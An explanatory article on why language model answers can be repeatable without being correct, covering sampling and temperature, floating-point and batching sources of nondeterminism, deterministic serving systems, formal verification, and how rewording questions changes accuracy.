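# Repeatability, Correctness and Formal Verification of Language Model Answers

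## What do repeatable, correct and verified mean for a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Its answer is repeatable if the same prompt under the same conditions produces the same answer again. The answer is correct if it is among those acceptable for the question. It is verified if someone has produced evidence that it meets a stated requirement. A language model's answer often has one of these properties without the others, in large part because of how the model produces text. People may expect the properties to occur together because they usually do with a pocket calculator.

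### How a model produces text

A model works with tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a mathematical account of the technology, says a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. It also describes the usual way to build one. A program starts from single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. Most common words end up as one token each.

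The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. A selection rule picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens.

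The probabilities come from training on a large body of text, and they describe how such text tends to continue. Further training on particular tasks or on human preferences shifts them. True sentences often get high probabilities because people write many true sentences, but no step in computing a probability compares the sentence with the facts.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number between 10 and 20", and a poorly trained model can reply only with the token "15", "13" or "17". The network gives these tokens raw scores, called logits, of 2, 1 and 0. To get probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. That gives 67% for "15", 24% for "13" and 9% for "17". Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities, so on about two runs in three this model would answer "15", which is not prime because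 it is 3 times 5.

Before this calculation, the program divides every score by the temperature, a number set by the user or the provider. A temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "15" to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. It is also called temperature zero, because sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. With greedy decoding, the invented model answers "15" every time, so lowering the temperature makes it more repeatable but less often right. If the correct answer, "13", had the highest score, lowering the temperature would make the model right more often.

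Greedy decoding does not guarantee the most probable reply. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "A" and 0.9 after "B". Greedy decoding picks "A" and produces a reply with probability 0.30, while the best reply starting with "B" has probability 0.36. To guarantee finding the most probable reply, a program would have to compare a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the reply's length. Baptista and colleagues call this intractable in practice.

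*The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching guide, shows how temperature affects real outputs. Asked for an unconventional cat name, a model at temperature 0.2 gave some version of "Sir Whiskerflame" all three times. At 1.4 it gave "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews". Temperature mattered much less on a factual question about the origin of the Japanese name Kannon. The core of the answer was right at every setting, although one reply at 1.4 garbled the Sanskrit script. With only a few replies per setting, this is just an illustration, but it fits the arithmetic, in which temperature changes how widely the draws spread around the model's most probable answers.

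The remaining setting is the random seed. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "15" if the number is below 0.67, "13" if it lies between 0.67 and 0.91, and "17" otherwise. Every run then gives "13" with a seed whose first draw is 0.80 and "15" with a seed whose first draw is 0.30, so the answer depends on an arbitrary number. Either way, the generation is deterministic, meaning that the prompt and the fixed settings, including any seed, determine every token of the output.

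Real services have only approximated exact repeatability. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised to try to return the same output for the same request but did not guarantee it. Microsoft shows that three requests with the seed 42 returned much more similar texts than requests without a seed. It warns that some variation can remain because the computing systems that run a model can change the result.

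### Repeatability and correctness

Research on language models has no settled vocabulary here. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) says that applied work often uses the terms in this debate interchangeably and inconsistently. It defines "reproducibility", in its technical sense, as getting similar findings when the same model is applied to new data, which is very different from getting the same text twice.

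Measurement science has needed stricter definitions. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organizations, maintains a standard vocabulary for the field. JCGM defines *measurement precision* as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree with one another under specified conditions, and *measurement repeatability* as precision under conditions that stay the same. *Measurement trueness*, by contrast, is how close the average of an infinite number of repeated measurements is to a reference value.

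Suppose a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. A person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it five times and reads 72 each time. The scale has perfect repeatability but poor trueness, and more readings would not reveal the error. A second scale shows 68, 71, 70, 72 and 69 for the same person. It is less repeatable, but its readings average exactly 70, and taking more would help. JCGM calls an error like the constant two kilograms systematic, because it stays the same or varies predictably from one measurement to the next. Detecting it requires an object of known weight or a better scale.

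The ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* uses "accuracy" to mean trueness and precision together. This can cause confusion when people apply it to language models, where "accuracy" nearly always means the share of answers that are right.

Repeatability carries over well to language models. JCGM's entry *repeatability condition of measurement* lists the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats close together in time. For a language model, the matching list would be the same model version, prompt, settings, software and hardware. JCGM adds that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only relative to a specified set of conditions. So the claim that a model is repeatable is incomplete without a list of what stayed fixed.

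Trueness applies less well to a language model's answers. The ISO standard covers only results on a continuous scale, where one can measure how far the average is from a reference value, and answers in words have no average. ISO's draft of the next *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) adds a chapter on nominal properties, such as blood group, which have no order. Many answers from a language model are closer to these than to weights.

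*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a useful definition of correctness for answers. It assigns each question a set of responses that count as correct, and an output is correct if it belongs to that set. The set for "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" contains 11, 13, 17 and 19. The set for "Name an even prime number" contains only 2. If the answer must be a number, the set for "Name a prime number between 24 and 28" is empty. The set depends only on the question, whatever the model usually outputs. For open-ended tasks, nobody can list the whole set, so researchers often use a substitute test, such as whether an answer's wording overlaps enough with a reference answer. The accuracy of the measured rate of correctness then depends on how well the test identifies correct answers.

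Once the scale's owner knows about the fault, they can subtract two kilograms from every reading, but someone whose model keeps answering "15" has no such fixed correction for its other answers.

### The four combinations

Repeatability is a property of a series of runs, while correctness is a property of a single answer, so each example of how the two combine needs several runs. The examples all use possible replies to the prompt "Name a prime number between 10 and 20".

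| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | "13", "13", "13" | "15", "15", "15" |
| **Not repeatable** | "11", "17", "13" | "15", "12", "18" |

Three runs of "15" are a stable error, which means the same wrong answer recurs across reruns or, in other cases, across rewordings of the question. A user who checked only whether the runs agree could not tell them from three runs of "13". The series "11", "17", "13" varies but contains no mistakes, and a user may prefer variety for a request like the one for cat names. Real series can also mix correct and incorrect answers, with "13" on one run and "15" on the next.

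Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, filled in such a grid with data. They put questions from financial exams and financial reports to two models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or shuffling the answer options. Of 23,170 observations, 84.5% were consistent and correct, 6.8% inconsistent and correct, 3.5% inconsistent and wrong, and 5.2% consistent and wrong. Consistency here means agreement among the answers to altered versions of a question, which is a different test from repeatability. A model under greedy decoding could give the same answer on every rerun of a prompt and still change it when someone reorders the options. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often exact reruns agree on a wrong answer, but they show that all four cells contain real cases.

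*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) applies the grid to whole models, plotting how often a model answers consistently against how often those consistent answers are right. The paper calls a model "consistent but unreliable" when it often answers consistently but few of those answers are right.

### What a verified answer has had checked

JCGM's entry *verification* defines the word as providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, so "verified" means little until someone names the requirement. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several senses, including confirming a claimed identity and confirming that something meets its requirements. A glossary from the software company Squoring includes a narrower sense from a software engineering standard, "formal proof of program correctness". A person who asks a language model for a verified answer may have any of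 three requirements in mind.

One question is whether this version of the model produced the text. Logs and digital signatures can be evidence that it did. Repeatability can be too, because anyone who has the model, the prompt and the settings can run it again and compare the texts. A match shows that the model produces the text from that prompt, although someone could have written the same words independently. Evidence of origin, however strong, doesn't show that the text is correct, since a perfect record may show that a model answered "15" when asked for a prime number.

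Another requirement is that the text follows from stated premises. Suppose the premises are that every odd number between 10 and 20 is prime and that 15 is an odd number between 10 and 20. The conclusion that 15 is prime follows from them, but it is false because the first premise is false. A model can also give a faulty argument for a correct answer. Baptista and colleagues asked a small model whether a man who drives from New York to Philadelphia on Monday, and back along the same route between the same hours on Tuesday, must be at some point on the road at the same time on both days. Under greedy decoding, the model correctly answered "Yes". When they also asked for a step-by-step explanation, the argument contained errors, including the assumption that the man ends both days in the same place. Checking only the final answer would have missed these errors.

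The remaining requirement is that the text is true in the ordinary sense of agreeing with the facts. "13 is prime" is true whether it comes from a textbook, a child or a language model. Truth differs slightly from correctness, which depends on the question. For example, "7 is prime" is true, but it is an incorrect answer to a request for a prime between 10 and 20.

For some questions, a formal proof can supply the evidence. This requires a specification, a proof and a proof checker. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what an output must satisfy. For the running example, it could require a whole number n greater than 10 and less than 20 that is not divisible by any whole number from 2 to n − 1. The outputs 11, 13, 17 and 19 all satisfy it, so a specification can allow more than one answer.

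A proof is a chain of steps that ends with the claim being proved. Each step is either an accepted starting point or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. To prove that 13 satisfies the specification, it is enough to show that 13 lies between 10 and 20 and that dividing it by each number from 2 to 12 leaves a remainder. No such proof exists for 15, because 3 divides it.

Formal verification means a machine-checked proof that something satisfies a specification. A proof checker, such as the kernel of the Lean proof system, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Verification needs only one copy of the answer, so it doesn't matter whether the model would return that answer again. But the checker works only on the formal statement, not the English question. If someone wrote "odd" in the specification where the question has "prime", the checker would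 accept a proof that 15 meets the specification.

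## Why does the same prompt give different answers, and how can they be made identical?

On most hosted services, the same prompt can produce different text even with greedy decoding, which involves no chance. Computers round numbers when they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies with how busy the server is. These tiny differences sometimes swap the two top-ranked tokens, and every later token then builds on a different text. Sampling with a fixed seed has the same problem, because the probabilities may change between runs even though the random draws are the same.

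### Rounding and the order of addition

Language models store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows how this loses precision, using a format with three significant decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but three digits can hold only 1,250, so the computer drops the remaining 3.4.

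Since any addition can lose digits, the result can depend on which numbers the computer adds first. In ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because adding 0.1 to 1e20 (1 followed by 20 zeros) leaves it unchanged. But 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. In another demonstration, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their exact sum is zero, but the program got 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

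A model's token scores come from a very large number of sums, many with thousands of terms. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, can spread a sum over many cores and add the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. Some GPU programs do this, but the ones that compute a language model's scores normally don't, so this popular explanation for varying outputs is usually wrong. Thinking Machines Lab tested it by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the result was the same to the last bit every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same replies.

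### From a busy server to a different text

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch because this uses the GPU far more efficiently. The same prompt can therefore be processed with different requests each time, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. For each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, the GPU runs a small program called a kernel, and how the kernel runs depends on the batch size.

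*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on two processors. If the batch has only one row, the kernel splits that row between the processors so that both have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d.

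Suppose the row is 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the computer keeps three digits. If it adds from left to right, each 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, so the result is 100. If it splits the row in two, the partial sums are 100 and 0.8, and their total of 100.8 rounds to 101. The exact sum is 101.2. The user sent the same request both times, and only the number of other users differed.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the rest of the batch, and most standard kernels are not. Thinking Machines Lab computed the first row of a matrix product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Each entry in the row was a sum of 4,096 products that could each reach about a million, and the two versions differed by up to 1,669. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways that scheduling affects results. For example, a server can reuse stored work from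 an earlier request that began with the same text, which changes how the kernels group the numbers.

Most of these differences don't change the text. In the invented model that scores "15" at 2 and "13" at 1, no realistic rounding error would close the gap. Rounding can change the chosen token only when the top scores are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one such near-tie in the model Qwen3-8B. At step 280 of a reply, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs, which reversed the order of two competing tokens. The experiments used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so the score had moved by the smallest possible step.

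The prompt in that example was alone in its batch. The variation came from one implementation of attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, and the runs became identical when the researchers switched that implementation off. So although changes in the batch are a major cause of variation on shared servers, they are not the only one.

Once one token differs, the model computes its next probabilities from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the replies diverge. They ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B to get reference replies of 512 tokens, then sent the same requests again at six per second. The new replies often matched the references for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first mismatch, most replies soon had almost no tokens that matched the reference at the same position.

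In its main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with public weights, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

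### How much hosted models vary

When a question has a definite answer, a change in the answer matters more than a change in wording. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from college mathematics to picking the funniest edit of a film title. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran every task ten times. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs of the same model on the same task.

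The researchers found that on a navigation task with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions but produced identical text for only 46%. On college mathematics, the figures were 50% and 0%. Longer replies were less stable, which fits the mechanism, since each additional token is another chance for a near-tie.

The paper also reports a gap of up to 70% between best and worst possible performance. The best case counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst case counts it only if all ten did. For Mixtral on college mathematics, these figures were 75% and 3%, but no two actual runs were nearly that far apart.

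These models are old. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the variation because they could not see inside the hosted services. However, the smaller Llama model gave deterministic results on their own GPUs without any speed optimizations, which suggests that the serving systems were the cause. Some of the tasks were also small. College mathematics had 100 questions, so each changed answer could move the score by one percentage point.

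A more controlled test from November 2026 found much smaller effects on accuracy. Xin and colleagues used SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, to answer the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark with greedy decoding at three levels of load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.71% and 94.01%, a difference of about four problems, so changes from wrong to right must have largely offset changes from right to wrong. Other changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

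Harder problems with longer replies seem to be more sensitive to how the model is run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can change the response under greedy decoding. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, accuracy varied by up to 9%.

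### Ways to make the outputs identical

A server could process one request at a time, but this would waste most of the GPU's capacity. The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab instead add numbers in the same order for every batch size. To sum over 1,000 stored positions, an ordinary attention kernel might split them into four parts of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of parts when the workload changes. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three parts of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries don't move. But a fixed order is often not the fastest one for a given batch.

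The company measured the slowdown separately, on the much smaller model Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard settings of vLLM, another open-source serving program. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with a better attention kernel. Secondary accounts sometimes merge the two experiments. For example, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) attributes the 1,000 completions from the other experiment to Qwen3-8B and reports a slowdown of 61.5%, which matches the increase from 26 to 42 seconds.

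Both serving programs have since added such modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, which builds on the Thinking Machines work. Later systems are designed to cover more sources of variation or to reduce the overhead.

**Tree-based kernels** keep the grouping of additions the same when the number of GPUs changes. Servers often split a large model's layers across several GPUs and add up the partial results, so moving from two GPUs to four otherwise changes the grouping, even if every kernel is batch-invariant. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe kernels that add the terms in fixed pairs, then add the resulting sums in fixed pairs, and repeat until one total remains. With eight partial sums, the first is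 always added to the second and the third to the fourth, whether one GPU holds all eight or four GPUs hold two each.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered AIME problems in 12 configurations (four GPU counts with three batch sizes each), using fixed seeds. Ordinary serving produced 12 different texts per problem, one for each configuration. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to about eight, and adding tree-based kernels reduced it to one.

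**LLM-42** lets the server generate tokens in the usual fast way, then checks them every few dozen tokens by replaying them in a computation of fixed shape, which always rounds the same way. If the replay produces the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the replay's token, discards everything after it and continues from there. Gond and colleagues call this step verification, but it only compares the tokens with a second run of the same model. In their tests, more than half of the requests needed no correction. Users can request the check only where they need it, which suits services that handle both software tests and creative writing.

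**CoRun** relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most standard kernels treat every position in a batch alike as long as the batch's shape stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in a batch of fixed size, for example 256 positions, filling empty positions with padding. Zhao and colleagues report 15% to 324% higher throughput than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The padding wastes computation when the server has few active requests. With only one, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 positions.

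**BlockLock**, from November 2026, also fixes the shape but lets requests share the reading stage. In its main version, the server sorts prompts into length classes, pads each prompt to the standard width of its class and puts it in a fixed row of a batch with a fixed number of rows. The other rows can then hold any requests from the same class. In tests by Qi and colleagues, pairs of runs with different companion requests gave the same text 52.59% of the time under ordinary batching and every time with BlockLock. They found it about three times as fast as their imitation of CoRun, but that comparison used groups of only four requests, where CoRun's padding slows it most.

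**Detent**, also from November 2026, observes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch still affects the result because the server uses it to decide which kernel to run and with which settings. Detent analyses the program that makes this decision, finds the smallest set of values it must hold constant, and tunes them to the expected traffic. For Llama-3.1-70B, six values were enough.

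| System | What it holds fixed | Reported cost | Where it does worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based kernels, by Zhang and colleagues | Order of addition within and across GPUs | 22–63% more latency than ordinary serving | Every request pays the cost |
| LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues | Shape of the replay | 2% fewer tokens per second when one request in 11 needs repeatability | Many requests need repeatability |
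| CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues | Shape of the batch during generation | 32.6 ms per generation step in one test, against 19.4 ms normally | Few simultaneous requests |
| BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues | Batch size and each request's row and width | 5.4–6.9% more latency than standard vLLM | Prompts of very uneven length |
| Detent, by Xin and colleagues | Values that decide which kernel runs | 4–17% more latency per token than normal | Traffic that differs from what it was tuned for |

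The models, hardware and workloads differ, so the systems in the table can't be ranked precisely. But the results suggest that exact repeatability now adds much less overhead than it used to. In the same tests where Detent's overhead was 4–17%, the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang had 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal latency.

CoRun, BlockLock and Detent all assume the same model, hardware and software, so none of them guarantees the same text everywhere. BlockLock also does not guarantee the same text when the batch size changes.

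The built-in deterministic modes can also fail to produce identical token scores. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores bit by bit while varying how the server handled a request. Every deterministic mode tested on Gemma3-4B showed mismatches. When vLLM's batch-invariant mode read the same prompt in pieces of different sizes, none of the 90 comparisons matched. *Vosti* cautions that these modes may never have been meant to cover such changes.

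Qin and colleagues formally verified that their own system, Vosti, is deterministic. The specification requires that, with the same model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampling state get identical scores and tokens at every position that both reach. Machine-checked proofs cover the scheduling, the memory management and the kernels, but assume that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Vosti also passed all 5,488 bit-by-bit comparisons on seven models. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always outputs token number zero would meet the same specification, so the proof establishes that Vosti's answers are repeatable without showing that they are correct.

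### What identical output is good for

The use with the clearest measured benefit is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the well-rewarded ones. In a simple version, each step updates the model's weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + μ · E[R(a) · ∇ log π(a, θ)]

Here a is a generated answer, R(a) is its reward, π(a, θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives it, and μ is the size of the step. The symbol ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the log-probability fastest, and E is the average over answers drawn from the model. The rule assumes that the answers are drawn with the same probabilities that appear inside the logarithm. In practice, a fast serving program generates the answers and a separate training program computes the update, and rounding makes the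 two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer.

This mismatch can ruin a training run. In an experiment by Xin and colleagues with a small reasoning model, the average reward under ordinary serving fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With Detent and a matching trainer, the two programs agreed exactly and the reward rose to 0.843. Zhang and colleagues trained another small model on school mathematics. After training, it solved 73% of the problems on the first try with tree-based kernels, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with neither. A standard statistical correction for the mismatch can also prevent a collapse in reward without making the arithmetic identical, as Thinking Machines Lab found. Repeatability can therefore make a model more accurate by improving its training, but making an already trained model repeatable does not have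 this effect.

Debugging is a more everyday use of repeatability, because a developer who can reproduce a faulty reply exactly can change one thing at a time until the fault disappears. Repeatability matters most when a model's output triggers actions. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that asked a model to call a function in another program, and in two of them the call changed with the shape of the batch. In systems where several models work together, one such change can alter all the later steps.

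Repeatability removes a source of noise from model comparisons. If one model scores 0.3 points above another on GSM8K, the load on the server could account for the whole difference, as it did between runs of the same Qwen model. With deterministic serving, anyone with the same setup gets the same score. But no order of rounding is more correct than another, so that score is only one of several the model could have received. Atil and colleagues recommend reporting the highest and lowest scores over several runs, but repeating a deterministic run gives the same score each time and so doesn't show that range.

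Exact repeatability also lets an auditor check a provider's record by rerunning the prompt. A mismatch is evidence that the provider used a different model or different settings, or altered the text. Hatta argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an audit has to check whether the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. Xin and colleagues list EigenAI as a system that audits this way. They also list TOPLOC and DiFR as methods that can check a model's output even when reruns do not match exactly.

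A cryptographic proof of inference lets someone check a run without repeating it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. When it runs the model, it also computes a proof that these weights, applied to the stated input by the stated procedure, give the stated output. This takes more computation than running the model alone, but checking the proof can take far less, and some proofs keep the weights secret. A valid proof rules out the possibility that the provider secretly substituted a cheaper model or edited the reply, but like other evidence of origin, it does not show that the output is correct.

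## Does a deterministic model give the single correct answer?

Determinism and correctness are independent properties. A deterministic model gives a single answer to each prompt, but that answer can be wrong, and the question may have several correct answers or none.

### Functions and acceptable answers

In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. A deterministic model is a function f from prompts to texts, where f(x) is the text it returns for the prompt x. The settings and any seed are part of f, so changing the seed can give a different function.

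A deterministic model is a function f that gives exactly one answer, f(x), to each question x. Correctness is a relation, which can link one question to any number of answers. If R(x) is the set of acceptable answers to x, the model is correct on x when f(x) belongs to R(x). Determinism doesn't guarantee that f(x) belongs to R(x), or that R(x) has exactly one member.

Neither determinism nor correctness implies the other. A model that returns "42" to every prompt is perfectly repeatable, but it is wrong on every run when asked for 7 times 8. A model that answers the same question by picking at random between "56" and "fifty-six" is always correct, but two runs give the same text only half the time.

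If R(x) contains exactly one text, a model that is always correct has to return that text every time, as a pocket calculator does with sums. This is the only case in which correctness guarantees repeatability. Repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness, and the model that returns "42" is a counterexample.

### Questions with no, one or many right answers

The question "Who was the first king of the United States?" presupposes something false. If the answer must be a name, the set of correct answers R(x) is empty, but a deterministic model still returns something. If corrections count as answers, "The United States has never had a king" belongs to R(x). Graders have to decide which rule applies.

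"What is 7 times 8?" has one numerical answer, which can be written in several ways. "Name a prime number below 20" has eight correct answers: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. A deterministic model that always returns "13" and another that always returns "17" are both right every time, even though their answers differ.

Requests for computer programs usually have more correct answers than anyone could list. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson asked a model five times for a program that counts the rectangular blocks of exactly 107 entries in a table of numbers. The five programs all worked differently, and all were correct. When the researchers changed 107 to 111, they again got five different programs, but all were wrong. They judged each program by running it on a fixed set of tests and comparing its results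 with those of a known solution on random inputs.

The set of acceptable answers can also change while the question stays the same. In 2022, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" was Boris Johnson in August, Liz Truss at the start of October and Rishi Sunak in November. R therefore depends on the state of the world as well as the question, while f depends only on the prompt. A deterministic model given only this question would have returned the same name in all three months and been wrong in at least two of them. A developer can add the date or search results to the prompt, but that helps only because it gives f a different input.

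### When greedy decoding returns the less probable answer

Greedy decoding can return one answer every time even though the model assigns a higher probability to another. Suppose a model can start its reply with any of four tokens, and each reply ends in answer A or answer B. Replies that start with "The" always end in A, and the others end in B nine times in ten.

| First token | Probability | Share leading to A | Share leading to B |
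|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0 |
| "It" | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| "In" | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| "Probably" | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.135 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Greedy decoding returns A on every run because "The" is the most probable first token. But B has 54% of the probability, so it would appear more often than A if someone sampled many replies. The most probable text can also differ from the most probable answer. If every reply that starts with "The" is the same sentence, that sentence has a probability of 0.40, and every other text is much less probable because B's probability is spread over many wordings.

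A deterministic model's answer may be right or wrong. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. Greedy decoding always gives answer A, while sampling gives A 46% of the time and B 54% of the time. If A is "Canberra" and B is "Sydney", greedy decoding is always right and sampling is right 46% of the time. If A is "Sydney" and B is "Canberra", greedy decoding is always wrong and sampling is right 54% of the time. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which answer is correct.

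More generally, if sampling answers a question correctly with probability q, greedy decoding answers it correctly either every time or never. Average accuracy can stay about the same while the results on individual questions become more extreme. Honarvar and colleagues tested this on 60 programming problems, each in 100 versions with different numbers or strings. They gave each version to 22 models from 2024 or earlier, five times at the default temperature and five times at zero. Temperature zero made no practically meaningful difference to the share of correct programs for any model, but for seven models it clearly raised the share of versions solved on all five tries.

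GPT-3.5 Turbo's results were more extreme in both directions at temperature zero. At the default temperature, it solved 2 of the 60 problems perfectly, meaning it solved all 100 versions on all five tries, and it didn't always fail on any problem. At temperature zero, it solved 20 perfectly and always failed on 12. The researchers say these counts are not meant for statistical comparison, so they only illustrate the pattern.

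### What happens when someone rewords the question

A deterministic model is a function from prompts to answers, so it can give unrelated answers to two different prompts, however similar they are. Suppose it answers "Is 91 prime?" with "Yes" and "Is 91 a prime number?" with "No". The prompts mean the same thing, and the correct answer to both is "No", because 91 is 7 times 13. The model contradicts itself, but each answer is repeatable, so a user who kept sending the first prompt would never see the contradiction.

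*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) measured how often the wording of a question matters by testing 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. A language model wrote new versions of every question, and a program discarded those that were too close to the original. Two other models then judged whether each new version meant the same as the original, and a third checked that the two implied each other. Human annotators agreed with this procedure on 97% to 98% of the 1,072 pairs they examined. The study kept questions with at least five valid wordings, and the typical question had seven to ten. In the main experiment, the models answered with greedy decoding.

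The study defines a question's accessibility for a model as the share of the question's wordings that the model answers correctly. The accessibility profile is the distribution of these shares across a benchmark. The table gives the median across models for each measure.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Right on the original wording | Right on every wording | Right on some wordings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
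| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 49.3% | 18.5% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 93.8% | 77.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 | Harder mathematics | 84.0% | 68.9% | 23.6% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 70.6% | 46.1% | 37.0% |
| BFCL | Calling other programs | 74.2% | 58.2% | 23.5% |

The median model answered 93.8% of GSM8K questions correctly as originally worded, but only 77.8% correctly in every wording tested. When it got the original wording wrong, it got at least one other wording right 64% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the result on the original wording was the opposite of the result on most wordings for 15.3% of the questions.

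Some of this variation could come from the servers, since the greedy runs were not exactly repeatable. When Faghih and colleagues repeated greedy runs of the same wording, one run was right and the other wrong in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. For two different wordings, the figure was as high as 16.4%. The repeated runs used a separate sample of questions, so the comparison is rough. A larger check on GSM8K reran 6,596 wordings on four models, and 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed. Deterministic serving would remove the variation between identical runs, but most of the variation between wordings would remain.

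In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording a question also changed whether the answer was correct more often than resampling the same wording did at temperature 0.7. For example, Qwen3-8B's answers on TruthfulQA differed in correctness in 17.2% of cases across wordings and 6.6% across repeated samples.

Two models with the same average can have different profiles. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while a second model answers every question correctly in half its wordings. Both average 50%. If a user tries five random wordings of a random question, the chance that all five succeed is the average of A⁵ over the questions, where A is each question's accessibility. That is 50% for the first model and 3% for the second. The chance that at least one succeeds is the average of 1 − (1 − A)⁵, which is 50% for the first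 and 97% for the second. The second model is better if the user can recognize a right answer and try again, and the first is better if every answer is used without being checked.

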